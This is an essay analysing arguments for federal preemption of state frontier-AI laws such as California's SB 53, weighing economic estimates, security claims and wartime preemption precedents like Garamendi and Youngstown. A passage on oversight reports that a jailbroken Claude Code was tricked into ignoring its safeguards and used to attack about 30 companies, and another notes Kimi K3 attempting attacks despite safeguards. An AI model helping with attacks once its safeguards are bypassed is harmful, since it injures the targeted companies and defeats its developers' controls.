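The one large number in the debate is the $600 billion that preemption would supposedly save the federal government through 2035. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributes $39 billion of that to cheaper federal contracts. He expects the government to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. Workers who use AI are 15% more productive, according to CCIA's research. Wagener assumes, without giving evidence, that preemption would raise AI adoption among contractors by 20%, which would raise their productivity by 3% and save $39 billion (3% of $1.3 trillion).

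The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He assumes that this gain grows each year to about $660 billion in 2035 and that the government collects 17.3% of it.

The projection estimates AI's effect on the economy, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, but Wagener credits the whole gain to preemption. His table compares a baseline with no extra growth to an economy with preemption and the full 1.5%. This amounts to assuming that AI would add nothing to growth for ten years if state laws stayed in force. He is more cautious in his text, where he writes that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond 2035.

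The same method gives a very different answer under a different assumption. If state AI laws of every kind held back a tenth of the gain, preemption would bring in $56 billion in tax revenue over the decade. If the three frontier laws were responsible for a hundredth of that, their share would be about $560 million. Both fractions are invented, but nobody has yet offered evidence for better ones.

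Such choices change Wagener's estimates considerably. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he put the total savings at up to $269 billion. The tax portion was then $204 billion, mainly because he added the same $120 billion to the economy each year instead of letting the gain accumulate. CFO Dive notes that CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, but the estimate would have the same flaw if a neutral economist had made it.

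Even if Wagener's estimate were right, it would be a poor guide to national security. It concerns how fast offices adopt AI tools, which depends mostly on laws about the use of AI. The race with China, as advocates describe it, is about how fast laboratories build frontier models.

#### Penalties and delays

The penalties in the frontier laws are tiny relative to what developers spend. For a company that spends $10 billion on development, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation is 0.01% of that spending. The size of the penalty doesn't show whether the law slows a company down, because a company that obeys the law never pays the penalty. It still has to pay staff to write the reports, and it may have to delay a release.

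Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day, and its developer delays the release by two weeks to finish a transparency report. The delay postpones $280 million in sales, 280 times the maximum penalty. If the closest Chinese rival is 93 days behind, the developer also gives up 15% of its lead.

That loss would not necessarily grow with each release. If every model came out two weeks late while work on the next one continued on schedule, the lead would shrink by two weeks in total. Delays would add up only if they also slowed research, for example because engineers were answering auditors' questions instead of training the next model.

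SB 53 gives companies little reason to wait two weeks. The American Mind essayist writes that developers must follow their safety plans at least until California approves them, but the law has no approval step or waiting period. Companies can use the system cards they already publish as the transparency report the law requires. A company's own framework could still delay it. If the company had promised to spend a month testing each model for bioweapons risk, SB 53 would require it to keep that promise or publicly justify a change.

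New York's requirement to have a disclosure statement on file could more plausibly block a release, though a company can file well ahead of time. Illinois's audits check past compliance and don't have to come before a release. As the three laws are now written, the second premise is unproven and probably false.

#### The worry about stricter laws

The American Mind essay partly concedes this. It calls SB 53 "much tamer than it could have been" but objects on principle to letting a state make such rules at all, because the next law might be harsher.

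That is the best argument for the second premise, and some defenders of state regulation have made it stronger. Jason Wu's *Techno-Federalism*, in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, proposes that states license AI developers, who would have to prove before deployment that their systems meet standards for safety, adaptability and non-discrimination. If California adopted a system like that and took four months to review each model, the review could use up a 93-day lead. California is already planning further steps toward mandatory safety standards.

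Congress could wait until a state passes such a law and then override it. Advocates of preemption can reasonably answer that Congress is slow, and that a developer deciding where to spend billions of dollars needs to know the rules beforehand. That answer supports a federal ban on state licensing of frontier models, but it gives much less support to ending state requirements to report incidents and publish frameworks, because those don't require developers to get anyone's permission.

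### The rules Chinese developers face

Advocates of preemption often contrast America's legal complications with China's ability to act without them. The American Mind essayist writes that the Communist Party can carry out its vision across the country "with ease." Gonzalez and colleagues, however, say that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and has been catching up anyway.

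Wu's account supports their claim that China regulates AI heavily. China issued national rules on recommendation algorithms, AI-generated or altered media, and generative AI between 2022 and 2023, when the United States had no comparable statute. But the rules Wu describes are meant to secure the party's control over information, promote technological self-sufficiency, and keep AI content in line with "socialist core values." They are not evidence that Chinese developers must plan for catastrophic risks as SB 53 requires. A Chinese company could spend months making sure its chatbot gives no forbidden political answers without testing whether it can help someone build a weapon.

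Policy also varies within China. Wu describes how cities and provinces try out policies that Beijing may later adopt. Shanghai's Lin-Gang district, for instance, experimented with foreign-invested data centers while national rules limited foreign ownership to 50%. In April 2024 the industry ministry relaxed the limit in four places and added a licensing system to vet the investors. Foreign cloud companies that want to store data in China still face security and storage rules that vary by province.

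The contrast has some basis, because Beijing can end a local experiment when it chooses, while Washington needs a valid federal law to displace SB 53. Still, China narrowed the gap while it had both national rules and local variation. This shows that rapid progress is possible under regulation, although Chinese models might have improved faster without it or with better chips. DW (2026) reports that American limits on chip sales pushed Chinese firms toward open models built on "good enough" technology.

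The same caution applies to the United States. The American lead on general tests has looked shorter since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but that is no evidence that SB 53 shortened it. Most of Anthropic's releases that year appear to fall below the law's threshold, and China's progress has many other explanations.

### Uniform rules and weaker rules

The third premise combines the complaint that state rules differ with the complaint that they are too strict, and the two call for different remedies.

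If Congress replaced every state frontier law with a nationwide version of Illinois's law, including its yearly audits, the patchwork would be gone, but developers would have at least as many duties as they have now. That should satisfy anyone who objects only to the variety of state laws. Those who still object want weaker rules, and have to explain why weaker rules would be safe.

Metzger worries that small startups could not afford lawyers to follow different rules in many states, which is an argument for uniformity. He also thinks that many state laws address harms that are far-fetched or have not happened, which would be as much a reason to oppose a federal law as a state one. Wagener likewise objects both to inconsistencies between states and to "unduly high regulatory burdens in particular states." The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard," which would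 be both uniform and weak.

The three frontier laws do not conflict with one another, so a uniform rule would fix little beyond duplicate filings and the risk that the laws will diverge.

The R Street Institute and Metzger both cite the 1990s as a precedent, when Congress passed the Telecommunications Act and the Internet Tax Freedom Act and the internet flourished. The precedent shows that Congress can keep states from breaking up a national market, but it is weaker evidence about safety rules. The internet's growth had many causes, and a ban on new taxes on internet access provides little guidance on how to handle a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

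#### Faster, safer or both

The third premise is that a federal rule would be faster and equally safe. Whether that holds depends on the rule, and the more clearly a proposal meets one condition, the harder it is to show that it meets the other. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would keep most of the duties in the state laws and add outside verification and emergency orders. It might well make the country safer, but a 90-day emergency order could slow a developer far more than anything in SB 53. The White House recommendations would certainly be lighter, because they offer no federal equivalent of the state duties.

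Advocates could reply that one expert federal office might review a dangerous model faster than several state offices could. That would be a good reply if states licensed models, but no state office currently reviews models before release, so a federal review would add a step, however efficient it was.

Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* identifies a related gap in the White House's plan to preempt state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI. The phrase echoes the *Pike* test for burdens on interstate commerce, but the plan omits that test's weighing of a law's burdens against its benefits. Taken literally, the plan could preempt a law that cost developers $50 million even if the law prevented a disaster.

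#### The conservative objection

Some conservatives reject preemption unless federal standards come first. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Autumn Dorsey (2025) argues that preempting state laws without replacing them would help China. She reasons that a country wins the AI race by getting people to use the technology, and that China's government can order people to adopt AI, while Americans have to trust it first. She cites surveys in which 83% of people in China saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, against 39% in the United States, and in which three out of four people said safeguards such as adequate regulation would make them more willing to trust AI.

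Her evidence comes from surveys, which don't show that regulation raises adoption in practice, let alone that SB 53 does. Few people choosing a chatbot are likely to have heard of SB 53. Her main examples of harm, such as chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves, also have little to do with frontier AI laws.

Dorsey's point about sequence is stronger and doesn't depend on the surveys. She would have Congress pass federal standards first and override conflicting state laws afterward. Metzger and Americans for Prosperity would have Congress stop the states now, at least for a time, and work out national rules later. The history of car emissions supports Dorsey's order, because carmakers began asking for a national standard only when several states were writing their own. A developer already free of state rules would have less reason to help pass federal ones. Metzger wants Congress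 to wait mainly so that it can see how AI affects society before it writes rules, but a moratorium would remove the state experiments Congress could learn from.

### From a federal rule to preemption

The fourth step assumes that a federal rule would replace the state laws. A moratorium alone provides no such rule, so its supporters must also assume that the country would be as safe without any frontier AI rules.

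Metzger writes that consumer-protection, privacy and product-safety laws already apply to AI and that states can enforce them. But those laws mostly work after someone has been hurt, and AI companies contest whether they apply. According to Just Security, chatbot developers have argued in lawsuits over suicides and violence that their chatbots are services and so fall outside product-liability law. Wu adds that companies often treat fines as a cost of doing business. If an accident killed thousands of people, compensation would be a poor substitute for prevention, and the company might not be able to pay it.

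Even a good federal rule would not justify displacing everything in the state laws. If the problem is delay, Congress could override only the duties that cause it. It could leave in place California's protection for employees who report dangers, which does not delay any release. If the problem is duplicate reporting, Congress could require states to accept a copy of the federal report. Advocates of preemption might answer that developers need a clear rule, and that sorting through state laws one duty at a time would take years of litigation. But Congress can write a clear rule preempting a few duties as easily as one preempting a whole field, provided that it names the duties.

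### Does disclosure help adversaries?

A different security argument is that public reports about frontier models might be useful to a hostile government. This argument would apply even if state laws cost developers nothing, but the advocates quoted above do not make it.

A safety framework might reveal that a company tests for dangerous abilities only after training ends, leaving earlier versions untested on its servers. It might describe who can approve access to model weights, which would help a spy identify whom to bribe. A summary of test results could confirm that a model has an ability that foreign engineers thought was out of reach. Each detail might be harmless by itself but valuable in combination with others.

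The state laws let developers redact such details, but the developer must judge which ones are sensitive without access to American intelligence about what China already knows. It might publish something that a federal analyst would have kept secret, or claim a security risk to hide an embarrassing test result.

Federal practice suggests that the danger is manageable. In their assessment of Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model, the governments publicly disclosed how often the best models could take over a target and that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A state transparency report can be much vaguer. The officials who published the assessment evidently thought that the public benefit outweighed the help to adversaries.

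The argument is also more about publication than about states. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish frameworks and reports too, with redactions, so preempting state laws through that bill would leave most of the exposure in place. Congress could address this directly by letting a federal official with access to classified information review proposed disclosures within, say, ten days. States could keep their laws, and developers would get better advice about what to redact. The argument is stronger for confidential filings, where a single federal recipient would have a real advantage because each additional government office that holds them is another possible target.

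### Federal expertise and a single voice

The federal government knows things about weapons and foreign powers that states do not. Suppose American intelligence learns that a hostile country's weapons program is stuck on one chemical step. Only officials with access to that secret would know that a model that explains the step is unusually dangerous. The federal government can also test models in ways that a state office would struggle to match. To assess Kimi K3, British and American officials ran leading American models with their safeguards switched off and used both public and private tests.

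The White House relies on this difference when it cites the "national security implications" of AI development. As Just Security points out, those implications do not show that states cannot regulate, but expertise could still affect how well they do it.

Whether a state needs classified knowledge depends on what it is trying to do. State officials don't need any to receive a report that a model has injured someone, or to notice that a company failed to publish a plan, but they might need a great deal to decide whether the plan was good enough. The three state laws require the reports and plans but leave that judgment largely to developers. A licensing system like Wu's would require state officials to make the judgment themselves, which would make the case for federal control much stronger.

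Federal experts also need information from developers. A federal reporting duty would supply it whether or not state duties continued.

The argument for a single voice abroad is that state laws could interfere with diplomacy. If Washington and Beijing agreed to exchange confidential reports of AI accidents, and California then demanded that the Chinese developer Moonshot publish information the negotiators had promised to protect, California could damage the agreement without meaning to. Such a clash is hypothetical for now, because California's SB 53 does not address foreign governments and treats developers alike wherever they are based. A federal rule aimed at preventing that clash would also be far narrower than one that removed state duties from American companies.

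Wu is wary of letting the executive branch set the boundary. He finds that neither Congress nor the courts have defined "national security" well, and that presidents of both parties have used the term loosely. The first Trump administration invoked it to justify trade barriers without clear criteria, and the Biden administration sometimes described risks to democratic values as security threats without naming a concrete harm. Wu would still let federal regulators act on national-security grounds, but under written guidelines that state the legal basis, the purpose and an end date, with review by courts and Congress.

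His example of a suitable guideline, for microchip supplies, limits what counts as a security risk to "known, verifiable threats" to industries that national defense depends on. A similar test for AI would require the White House to say which duty in SB 53 threatens which defense activity. None of the advocates' texts specifies this.

### Oversight as a security measure

Opponents start from the same premise about China but argue that if an American lead in AI is so valuable, the country should worry about losing it through theft, sabotage or failure as well as through delay.

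Attackers directed by China used a jailbroken version of Anthropic's Claude Code, meaning one tricked into ignoring its safeguards, to attack about 30 companies. The American Mind essayist takes this as evidence that China still needs American models. It is also evidence that China can use an American model when the model's safeguards fail, and building a model first is of doubtful value to the United States if its rivals can use it too.

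Theft would be worse, because a rival with a copy of the weights could remove the safeguards. Suppose the lead is 93 days and stealing the best American model would erase it. A rule that delayed the model by one day would still increase the expected lead if it lowered the chance of theft by more than about 1.1 percentage points. This rough calculation considers only the lead, but it shows why someone who cares only about beating China might want strict security rules.

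A military that depends on commercial AI has similar reasons to worry about sabotage and failure. An employee working for a foreign government could alter a model to give subtly wrong answers, or a company rushing to release a model might miss a serious defect. Wu argues that winning the race requires safer and more reliable systems, and that companies left to themselves often put short-term gains ahead of resilience.

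Developers have less incentive than the country to guard their models, although they have strong reasons to protect something that cost them billions of dollars. If a model's weights are stolen, the developer loses sales and reputation, but the country may also lose a military advantage, which no customer pays the developer to protect.

The state laws address these security concerns only partly. The duty to publish a safety framework exposes a company with no serious plan for protecting its weights, and California's whistleblower rules may reveal other weaknesses. But the laws set no minimum level of security, and they do not require companies to report thefts that hurt nobody. The security argument therefore supports oversight of frontier developers more strongly than it supports oversight by the states. A federal law with a strict duty to report theft would address the concerns more fully.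 Until Congress passes one, the state duties are the main ones in force or about to take effect.

Wu's broader theory helps explain what would happen if Congress preempted state AI laws. He describes AI policy in both the United States and China as a contest among central governments, local governments and technology companies. The companies write standards, lobby officials and exploit differences between jurisdictions. In the United States, he adds, they have also gained influence over state lawmaking, so a state law is not always an independent check on them.

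On that account, preemption gives the federal government authority over developers if Congress replaces state duties with federal ones. If Congress only removes the state duties, most of that authority passes to the companies, which would then decide for themselves how well to protect the models that advocates of preemption say the country's security depends on.

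## What war and foreign policy let Washington take over from the states

The Constitution lets Congress declare war, raise and supply armed forces, and regulate foreign trade, and it makes the president commander in chief, but no clause suspends ordinary state law when a war starts. California would lose the power to enforce SB 53 during a war over Taiwan only if a judge found that SB 53 conflicted with a valid federal law or action.

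Judges have found that state laws conflicted with federal authority when the laws interfered with diplomacy or when Congress had taken over part of the economy to fight a war. The outcome of most of these cases depended on whether Congress had passed a statute.

### State laws that judge foreign governments

An Oregon resident died in 1962 without a will, and the only heirs lived in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners living abroad inherit only if their country gave Americans equal inheritance rights, let Americans receive money from estates there, and would not confiscate what the heirs received. If the heirs could not prove all of this, the state could take the property.

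In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Oregon's law on foreign heirs intruded on foreign affairs, although Congress had passed no conflicting statute and the Justice Department did not claim that the law unduly interfered with diplomacy. The justices objected that Oregon's judges had begun evaluating foreign governments. In an earlier case, Bulgarian heirs had lost because Americans needed a license from Bulgaria's national bank to take inherited money out of the country, and Bulgaria complained to the State Department. Oregon's courts had also accepted the Polish ambassador's word about confiscation but given little weight to statements by Czechoslovak officials.

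Enforcing SB 53 does not require California officials to judge foreign governments. They decide matters such as whether a developer filed a report on time. New York requires private developers to name their largest owners, regardless of the owners' nationality. A state law that barred developers with investors from "authoritarian" countries would be much easier to challenge.

The justices in *Zschernig* also disagreed about how much a state law's validity can depend on circumstances such as war. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the answer could not change with "the shifting winds at the State Department." On his view, a state law that intrudes on foreign affairs is invalid in both war and peace. The majority, by contrast, wrote that state inheritance rules must yield "if they impair the effective exercise of the Nation's foreign policy," and a law that was harmless in peacetime might begin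 to do that in a war.

The Supreme Court has hardly used *Zschernig* since, but the Ninth Circuit has. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), it struck down a California law that helped heirs of Armenian genocide victims sue insurers. The court did not require proof that the law conflicted with any particular federal policy. The judges thought California was taking a position on a sensitive foreign question rather than really regulating insurance. SB 53 is easier to defend because California can point to a danger to its own residents.

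### Disclosure laws that cut across diplomacy

In June 1996, Massachusetts barred its agencies from buying from most companies that did business in Burma. Three months later, Congress imposed its own, narrower sanctions. It let the president add to them if repression grew worse, lift them if Burma made progress, or waive them for national security. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal statute preempted the state law. Congress had given the president sanctions to bargain with, and he had less to offer Burma's rulers if Massachusetts kept its own.

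The justices rejected Massachusetts's argument that both laws had the same goal and that some companies could comply with both, because Congress had chosen how much pressure to apply as well as the goal. Since the federal statute was enough to preempt the state law, they declined to say whether the federal power over foreign affairs would have preempted it alone.

No such statute conflicts with SB 53 today. But if Congress let the president tighten or relax public disclosure about frontier models as part of negotiations with China, a state law that always required publication could take away one of his bargaining chips, and *Crosby* would then apply fairly directly.

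The harder precedent for California is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003; reproduced by FindLaw). It too concerned a California disclosure law, and Congress had not acted. Many European insurers had never paid out on life insurance policies that Jewish families bought before the Holocaust. A 1999 law required every insurer doing business in California to disclose all policies that it or any related company had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The state would publish the details in a registry and suspend the license of any insurer that refused.

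President Clinton preferred a voluntary approach. In July 2000 he signed an agreement under which Germany would set up a fund of 10 billion marks for people whom German companies had harmed under the Nazis. An international commission would handle the insurance claims. Stuart Eizenstat, a senior Treasury official, had already warned California that its law could wreck the commission's work and the German deal, but the state's insurance commissioner said he would fully enforce it.

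The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. The agreement with Germany had no preemption clause, but the majority found a clear conflict between the president's diplomacy and California's threats, writing that the state was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves." Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the dissenters that none of the agreements mentioned public disclosure, and that letters and testimony from officials should not be enough to displace a state law. She wanted the president to address the issue clearly first.

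A federal challenge to SB 53 would only partly resemble *Garamendi*. Both involve a California disclosure law, objections from federal officials and silence from Congress. But the president in *Garamendi* had made formal agreements with Germany, Austria and France. No comparable agreement appears to cover what American AI developers publish, and the December 2025 executive order is a domestic policy.

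The majority also thought California's interest was weak, because the law singled out European policies that were at least 55 years old. It contrasted the law with a generally applicable "blue sky" law, a state law requiring anyone who sells securities to disclose the facts investors need. SB 53 is much closer to a blue sky law, because it covers any developer above its thresholds and concerns dangers that Californians face now.

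A wartime agreement could change this. Suppose the president and Japan agreed that both governments would keep secret the weaknesses of a frontier model they were using for air defense, and California then demanded a report describing them. *Garamendi* would give the president a strong argument against that demand but a weak one against SB 53 as a whole, since the developer could redact the published version of the report and the agreement would not cover its other models.

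Whether federal policy can preempt state law without any agreement is less settled. In 2010 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, threw out state-law claims against the Italian insurer Generali even though the United States had made no such agreement with Italy. The court held that the government's general policy of resolving Holocaust claims through the international commission was enough. That reading would considerably help a wartime president, who could announce a policy without negotiating anything. But it is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's 2008 decision on a president's order to Texas.

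### What a president can do alone

*Youngstown*, the steel-mill case, remains the main precedent limiting what a president may do in wartime without Congress. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that the army could not do without steel.

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, let the government take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. In 1947 Congress had also considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, did not accept that a commander in chief could take private property to keep factories running at home.

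Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case set out the test courts still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in "a zone of twilight," where the outcome is uncertain.

If a president cited a blockade of Taiwan and ordered California to stop enforcing SB 53, California would argue that he was defying Congress, which had twice declined to preempt state AI laws. The president's lawyers could reply that declining to ban state laws is different from forbidding the president to act against them, and that *Garamendi* refused to treat congressional silence on foreign policy and national security as disapproval. California has the stronger argument, since several justices in *Youngstown* held the rejected 1947 proposal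 against Truman. Even if a judge agreed with the president's lawyers, the president would only be in the twilight zone and would still need a power of his own to rely on.

The order to Texas shows how hard that is. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row there. The International Court of Justice had held that the United States violated a treaty by not telling him and other Mexicans that they had a right to contact their consulate, and that American courts had to review their cases. In February 2005, President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

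In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the president's reasons, which included good relations with foreign governments and the protection of Americans arrested abroad, were "plainly compelling." It ruled for Texas anyway because the treaties did not themselves create law that American courts could enforce. Only Congress could turn them into such law, and because it had not passed a statute to do so, the president could not do it by memorandum.

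The government also relied on *Garamendi*. The Court replied that such cases involved "a narrow set of circumstances," agreements to settle civil claims against foreign governments or foreign citizens. Presidents had made such agreements for two centuries, and Congress had known about them and not objected. No president had ever ordered state courts to set aside their own rules the way Bush did.

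Presidents have no long record of suspending state safety laws by memorandum either, so *Medellín* is a serious obstacle to doing it in a war. It does not rule this out completely, because the majority agreed with the dissenters in a footnote that it is hard to believe a president acting under a treaty could never displace state law. Bush's memorandum also did not involve a battlefield. A president who ordered a developer's staff away from a server hall that the military was defending would have a much stronger claim to authority as commander in chief than one who ordered California to stop collecting reports.

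### Railroads, telephones and timber

Congress gave the president far more power during the First World War. In August 1916, before the country entered the war, it authorized him to take over transport systems "in time of war." Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917. A second statute, in March 1918, guaranteed the owners their average income from three earlier years, made the railroads' earnings federal property and let the president set rates. In May the federal Director General of Railroads set new rates nationwide, including for journeys within a single state.

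In February 1919, North Dakota's utilities commission sued to restore its own lower railroad rates. The state's highest court sided with the commission, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Northern Pac. Ry. Co. v. North Dakota* (1919). Although states had long controlled local rates, the justices refused to presume that this control continued. They reasoned that the war power belongs to the federal government alone and that Congress had clearly provided for a complete change to federal control.

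That reasoning is nearly the opposite of the presumption in favor of state law in *Wyeth*, the drug-label case. A developer challenging a state law under a wartime statute would cite the railroad case to argue that the presumption doesn't apply. The case would help most if the wartime statute, like the railroad statute, were clear.

State powers that Congress takes over for a war may not return to the states when the fighting ends. North Dakota sued three months after the armistice, and the statute let federal control continue until after a peace treaty.

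On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Dakota Central Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), about a similar takeover of telephone lines. In July 1918 Congress had let the president take control of the lines whenever he thought it necessary for national security or defense. He did so six days later, and the Postmaster General set new rates, including for local calls. The Court held that Congress had the power to authorize this and that judges could not second-guess whether conditions justified the takeover. Kansas had also sued over the telephone rates.

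Congress kept some state law in force even in these cases, where federal power was at its height. Both statutes preserved state taxes and "lawful police regulations," except for rules that affected such things as the movement of troops and war supplies. In the railroad case, the government's lawyers told the Court that "police regulations" covered safety and health rules, though they also argued that the railroads had become federal agencies beyond the reach of state police power. A duty to report dangerous incidents looks more like the safety rules that Congress preserved than the fares it took over.

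In 1918 the federal government was also running the railroads itself and keeping their revenue. A developer that sells a model to the Defense Department, even under a very large contract, is not in that position because it is still a private company with its own managers and profits.

Congress went further in the Second World War by applying price controls to the states themselves. Washington State wanted to sell timber from land it held for its schools, and its constitution required it to get full market value, which exceeded the ceiling under the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942. In *Case v. Bowles* (1946), the Supreme Court held that the ceiling bound states as well as private sellers. It refused to exempt "essential" state functions because it saw no workable way to distinguish them from other functions.

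*Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022) is the most recent case of this kind. Le Roy Torres, a state trooper and army reservist, came back from Iraq with lungs damaged by smoke from burning waste. Texas would not give him a different job that he could do. A federal statute lets returning service members sue state employers, but states can normally refuse to be sued for damages. The Court held 5–4 that when the states joined the Union, they gave up that protection against suits Congress authorizes under its power to raise and support armed forces.

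Congress had acted in both cases, which suggest that a wartime statute could bind state governments with unusual force. Such a statute might even let a company that supplies the military sue a state for damages if the state enforced a rule the statute forbids. Applying the cases to suppliers is an inference, and *Torres*, which concerned a soldier's job, may not extend to them.

### The state inquiries into telephone surveillance

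The federal government's fight with the states over telephone surveillance is the closest model for barring states from demanding disclosures. In May 2006, *USA Today* reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, records of millions of Americans' calls. State officials who oversee phone companies or enforce consumer law wanted to know whether the report was true. New Jersey's attorney general and two members of Missouri's Public Service Commission subpoenaed the companies, and regulators in Maine, Connecticut and Vermont opened inquiries.

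The Justice Department sued officials in all five states between June and October 2006. It argued that states had no authority to investigate federal intelligence work, that federal secrecy statutes and the foreign affairs power displaced the inquiries, and that any answer would expose state secrets. Even a denial could do harm, because if the companies that had not helped the NSA were free to say so, the silence of the others would identify them.

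Maine's regulators had ordered Verizon only to swear that its press releases, which denied parts of the newspaper's story, were true. In February 2007 a federal judge in Maine, John Woodcock, temporarily stopped the regulators from pursuing Verizon for contempt.

The suits then went to Judge Vaughn Walker in San Francisco, who was already handling private lawsuits over the surveillance. In July 2007 he refused to rule for the federal government, holding that neither existing federal statutes nor the foreign affairs power barred the state inquiries outright. He left open whether the state-secrets privilege, which lets the federal government keep sensitive evidence out of court, might still block particular answers. He allowed the inquiries to continue even though American troops were fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq and Congress had authorized the use of force after the attacks of September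 2001.

Congress ended them a year later. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008, which revised the law on foreign-intelligence surveillance, included a section now at 50 U.S.C. 1885b. Under it, no state may:

- investigate a communications provider's alleged assistance to an intelligence agency
- require anyone, by regulation or other means, to disclose information about such assistance
- impose an administrative penalty on a provider for such assistance
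- bring or continue a case to make a provider disclose it

The section applied to inquiries already under way and let the United States sue to enforce it. In June 2009 Walker ruled for the government, holding that Congress could forbid these inquiries despite the states' complaint that it was invading their sovereignty. He had considered the same inquiries and the same claims of danger two years earlier, and the main change since then was the statute.

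#### What an AI version might copy

The 2008 section protects only help given to intelligence agencies. States remain free to investigate a phone company's billing, its outages or its handling of customers' data for its own purposes. A similar section for AI could bar states from asking how a developer was helping a military operation, while leaving the developer's other duties under state law in place. Congress would not need to preempt a whole field of safety law to keep that help secret.

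In another respect the section is very broad. It has no end date, and no official has to find that a particular state inquiry would do harm. Congress was more careful in a neighboring section that protects companies from private lawsuits over surveillance, where the attorney general must certify certain facts and a judge checks whether substantial evidence supports the certification. An AI statute that copied only the ban on state inquiries would let a developer avoid them by calling its work "assistance", without anyone checking that claim.

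Part of this protection may already cover some AI companies. The law's definition of a communications provider includes companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public over a network, and "assistance" includes help of any form. A developer that sells access to its models online might qualify. If it does, a state could not demand to know what it had done for the NSA. No court appears to have decided whether such a developer qualifies. The section would not cover help given to parts of the military that are not intelligence agencies.

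*Murphy* came nine years after Walker's ruling and would give states a better argument today, because the 2008 section begins "No State shall have authority" and, like the sports-betting law, is worded as a prohibition on states. The government would probably still win. The section gives companies a right to be free of certain state demands, as airline deregulation gave airlines a right to set fares, and it is part of a detailed federal scheme that governs when many of the same companies must help with surveillance.

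### The meatpacking order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of their other work. The act has no general clause displacing state law, but Section 707 protects people from "damages or penalties" for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

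If the government orders a steelmaker to deliver armor plate first and a bridge builder gets its beams three months late, the steelmaker can use section 707 against the builder's claim for breach of contract. The section would help little if a worker at the same mill lost a hand in an unguarded machine, because the order did not require the mill to run the machine without a guard. The section also mentions only damages and penalties, so if a state asked a judge to order the mill to install a guard, the mill would have to argue that installing it would make the defense order impossible to fill or defeat the order's purpose.

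Companies have sometimes won in court without a formal government order. During the Vietnam War, officials pressed McDonnell Douglas and its suppliers to put military work first, and the company was late delivering dozens of jets to Eastern Air Lines. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the Fifth Circuit overturned a large jury award against the manufacturer and held that informal requests could also excuse the delays, since the government could have insisted on priority if the company had refused.

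Meat companies tried to get similar protection in 2020. COVID-19 was spreading through slaughterhouses that April, and several had closed, some under pressure from local health officials. On April 28 President Trump signed an executive order under the Defense Production Act that classed meat and poultry as critical materials and directed the secretary of agriculture to take appropriate action to keep plants open under federal health guidance. The Labor Department then announced that state and local authorities could not use that guidance to close a plant. The president's order was an instruction to the secretary, who does not appear to have issued a binding order to any plant, although news reports often described it as forcing plants to stay open.

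The order had some effect at first. Workers at a Smithfield plant in Milan, Missouri, had sued under state public nuisance and workplace safety law, asking a federal judge to make the company improve its safety measures. A week after Trump signed the order, the judge dismissed *Rural Community Workers Alliance v. Smithfield Foods* (2020). He reasoned that federal agencies should decide whether the plant was following federal guidance, but he did not hold that the act had displaced Missouri law.

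Companies did worse when families sued over deaths. Relatives of workers at Tyson's plant in Waterloo, Iowa, sued in state court, accusing the company of gross negligence and of misleading workers about the risk. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court under a statute for defendants who act under a federal officer. In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), the Eighth Circuit sent them back to state court because being part of an industry that the government calls critical did not mean that Tyson was doing the government's work. Trump also signed the order six days after Tyson had closed the plant, so it could explain little of what the company had done.

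The Fifth Circuit reached the same result in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), a case about workers in Texas. It found that federal officials had strongly encouraged Tyson to keep operating but had never ordered it to. Lower courts had split on the question until then. The rulings decided which court would hear the claims and left open whether section 707 might still defeat some of them.

The meat cases and the Eastern case can be reconciled. Military officials had asked for particular work to come first, which delayed the airliners, but no federal official had asked Tyson to mislead its workers. A company that wants federal protection from state law generally needs to show what the government asked it to do and why it could not do that and also obey state law. A president's statement that an industry matters to national defense establishes neither.

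### What war adds with a statute and without one

Congress's power over interstate commerce almost certainly covers AI development, so Congress hardly needs its war powers to preempt state laws on it. The war powers mattered in 1919 because the commerce power was then a doubtful basis for setting every local train fare. Judges now read the commerce power much more broadly.

If Congress passed a statute, war would mainly change how judges treat it. They might drop the presumption in favor of state safety law, as they did for the railroads, and they would be unlikely to question whether the emergency was real. They might also let Congress bind state agencies more tightly. The statute's wording would still limit how far judges could go. A power that begins "in time of war" would be open to dispute if China blockaded Taiwan and the United States stayed out of the fighting, while a ban like the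 one in the 2008 surveillance law would apply with or without a war. If Congress preserved state safety rules, as it did in 1918, judges would have to respect that choice too.

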